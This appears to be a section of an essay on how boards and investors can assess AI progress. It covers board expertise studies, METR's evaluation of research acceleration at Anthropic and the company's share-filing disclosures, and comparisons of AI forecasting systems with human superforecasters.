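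Companies can also put an expert on the board. *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), by Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT, identified directors with digital experience from their biographies. Among US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion, 24% had digitally savvy boards, and these companies had faster revenue growth and higher returns on assets. The difference became significant when a board had at least three such directors. A 2025 update from MIT added knowledge of AI to the definition. Companies whose boards met the new standard had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers'.

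Three part-time directors are unlikely to be responsible for a gap that large. Suppose technology companies grow by 20% a year and others by 5%, whoever is on the board. If technology companies make up 60% of the companies with savvy boards and 10% of the rest, the two groups will grow by 14% and 6.5% on average. A researcher would find a gap of 7.5 points even though the directors had made no difference. Comparing companies within an industry removes part of this problem, but a bank with excellent software may earn more and also find it easier to recruit technologists to its board. To separate cause from correlation, researchers would need to follow companies that lost a technical director for reasons unrelated to the business, such as a sudden illness.

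If a board needs three technical directors, few boards have enough. EY found that about 5% of S&P 500 directors have AI experience. The average board has 11 members, so that is about one such director for every two boards. A lone technical director may have little influence because the others can't tell when that person is right, which is Goldman's problem.

*Outside CEOs and Innovation* (2018), by Trey Cummings and Anne Marie Knott, offers more direct evidence of the value of technical knowledge. They measured research productivity by how much a company's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on research, with everything else unchanged. Productivity was lower under chief executives hired from outside the company, and Cummings and Knott attribute this to the outsiders' weaker grasp of its technology.

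That explanation is plausible, but companies often hire an outsider because something has already gone wrong, and research may have been getting worse before the new chief arrived. An outsider who was an engineer at a competitor may also understand the technology better than an insider who rose through finance. The study is about running a company's own research, so it is more relevant to Google DeepMind than to a retailer buying a chatbot. Someone with referred expertise, gained from research in a related field, might do well in either job, but these results can't show that.

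The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors is supposed to consist of people with no financial stake in the company who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. After a close reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

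### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's private data, which most advisers can't see. The fullest example so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

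METR's central estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, depends partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous period, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and that its team did not all agree on the conclusion.

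The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. As Bot Mutiny explains, METR thought the gap might exist because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Someone comparing developers would want to know which explanation is right.

METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2 times the original. AI would then have multiplied progress by about 1.7 rather than two. This calculation is rough because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

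Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up experiments far more quickly may still have to wait for the results, or find that none of the experiments was worth running. An investor who asked an Anthropic engineer about the speedup might therefore get an honest answer about six times as high as METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's progress.

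### How much the evaluator added

METR's access allowed it to correct an impression Anthropic had given. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. This was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.5. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

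METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The internal data also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The unreleased models made it much harder to believe that there had been one jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that. Access therefore seems to have mattered more than expertise. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because the developers had been saying in public that progress was speeding up. In this case,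 believing the developers, despite their stake in the claim, would have been more accurate than trusting independent experts without access.

Since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, readers have to judge METR instead of the evidence, and Goldman's tests work better for METR than for individual experts. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR runs on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR depends on their invitations, which might make it reluctant to offend them, but its record suggests otherwise. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly worded to reveal much about risk.

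The terms of access also matter, and a non-specialist can understand them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

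Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster. Outsiders can't judge whether he is right without seeing those details, so they have to take this on trust too.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors received two accounts of the same acceleration within a few weeks, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR was finishing its work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's filing. The relevant threshold in the company's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress, to which automated research plausibly contributes substantially. The company can meet this threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

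| Date in 2026 | Source | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before |
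| 9 November | Technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic didn't think this model met the threshold, but wasn't certain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are compatible because the technical document covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the amendment also considers future models. But an investor who stopped reading on 9 November would have missed the most important change. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether METR's assessment prompted that change.

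Anthropic's leaders had all of the company's data but, by the admission in the first amendment, noticed an acceleration only afterwards. As Zinner explains, the evidence lags behind the research because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the better model. Outsiders see that evidence even later than the company's leaders do.

METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "doubling" use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help. Anthropic's safety policy compares it with the progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Careful readers could therefore agree on METR's number and disagree about whether it meets the policy's threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both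 organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR considered a crossing plausible.

Someone who read both accounts could conclude that research at Anthropic had sped up a lot, that AI was probably the main reason, and that the company expected further acceleration. They would have an outside estimate of the speedup and an official decision that the company can be sued over if it misled investors. They couldn't learn which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The filing omits these details, and Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share.

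Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its progress, so it isn't obvious which way to correct its statements. Faster research makes its shares more attractive, but meeting a safety threshold brings extra duties and worries some investors. The SEC doesn't check the facts for investors either, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed upon the filing's accuracy or adequacy.

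The assessment covers only part of what matters for valuing Anthropic. METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions and answers, but much of the company's future revenue may depend on messier work. And if its rivals are speeding up as much, faster research may lower prices instead of raising profits.

### AI forecasters as advisers

An executive who can't afford a panel of experts can now ask an AI system for a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers aren't known when the systems make their forecasts. Half are dataset questions about figures such as share prices or economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events.

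In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. It had also become the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

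Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The AI systems had answered different, newer questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

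Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already criticised the comparison in April. The superforecasters had answered many questions under severe time pressure and without the teams in which they forecast best. Developers have since learned where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. The benchmark covers only yes-or-no questions and doesn't test whether AI can work out which question a client should ask. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that nonexistent data existed. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding fault with the benchmark, but readers can verify most of its criticisms from the benchmark's description.

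### Does the adviser add anything to the price?

Good Judgment also complained that some models copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, which already summarises other people's forecasts. Researchers found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's answers and those prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price. The scores below are from August 2026. Higher scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 50.

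| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The standard models did hardly better than guessing when they weren't given the market price. Even when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

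The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so access to them gave Cassi no advantage over the humans. But investors need to distinguish matching a market from beating it, because an adviser who repeats a freely available price can sound well informed without being worth a fee. Clients can test human advisers on AI the same way, by checking whether their forecasts were any better than a trend line.

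The scores are also hard to compare over time. Good Judgment reported in April that the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the fall to how the scale adjusts as harder questions enter the pool. Someone who saw only the two scores might have thought the superforecasters were getting worse.

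Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI programs answer the same new questions. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best programs on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question (confidence interval -2.37 to 4.87), compared with 20 points roughly a year earlier. If the professionals gave a 70% chance to an event that happened, programs trailing by 20 points would have given it 57%, and programs trailing by 1.25 points would have given it 69%.

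The two teams were very close by spring 2026, and the programs used models that developers have since replaced with better ones. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals outscored every program.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI progress?

Neither of these comparisons gives a separate score for questions about AI. Metaculus included some AI questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a share sale by mid-March, but mixed them with questions about petrol prices and global temperatures. ForecastBench's dataset questions draw on conflict records, economic statistics, financial data and Wikipedia, and a program could score well on all of these without any information about how quickly AI is improving.

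The best evidence available on whether forecasting skill transfers to AI comes from human superforecasters, and it gives reason to doubt that it does. In the 2022 tournament, they were about as accurate as the experts overall but less accurate on four questions about AI. The caution that helps on most subjects seems to have hurt them on AI.

Some AI forecasters are instructed to be cautious in the same way. Metaculus tells its own programs, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to "no". But it could lead to forecasts that are much too low for time horizons that double every few months, unless the program treats the trend, rather than the current level, as the status quo.

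One advantage of AI forecasters over human experts is that a client can ask them hundreds of questions and build up a track record within months. Every quarter, a company could give an AI forecaster the latest benchmark scores, ask it to predict the next quarter's, and compare its errors with those of a trend line. This would be a fairly cheap way to test the program on near-term questions about AI, but the program would have no more feedback than anyone else on its predictions of when AGI will arrive.

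A board is unlikely to gain much by asking several forecasting programs, because their numbers might differ slightly but share the same mistake. Of the ten highest-ranked programs whose makers answered a Metaculus survey, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecast.
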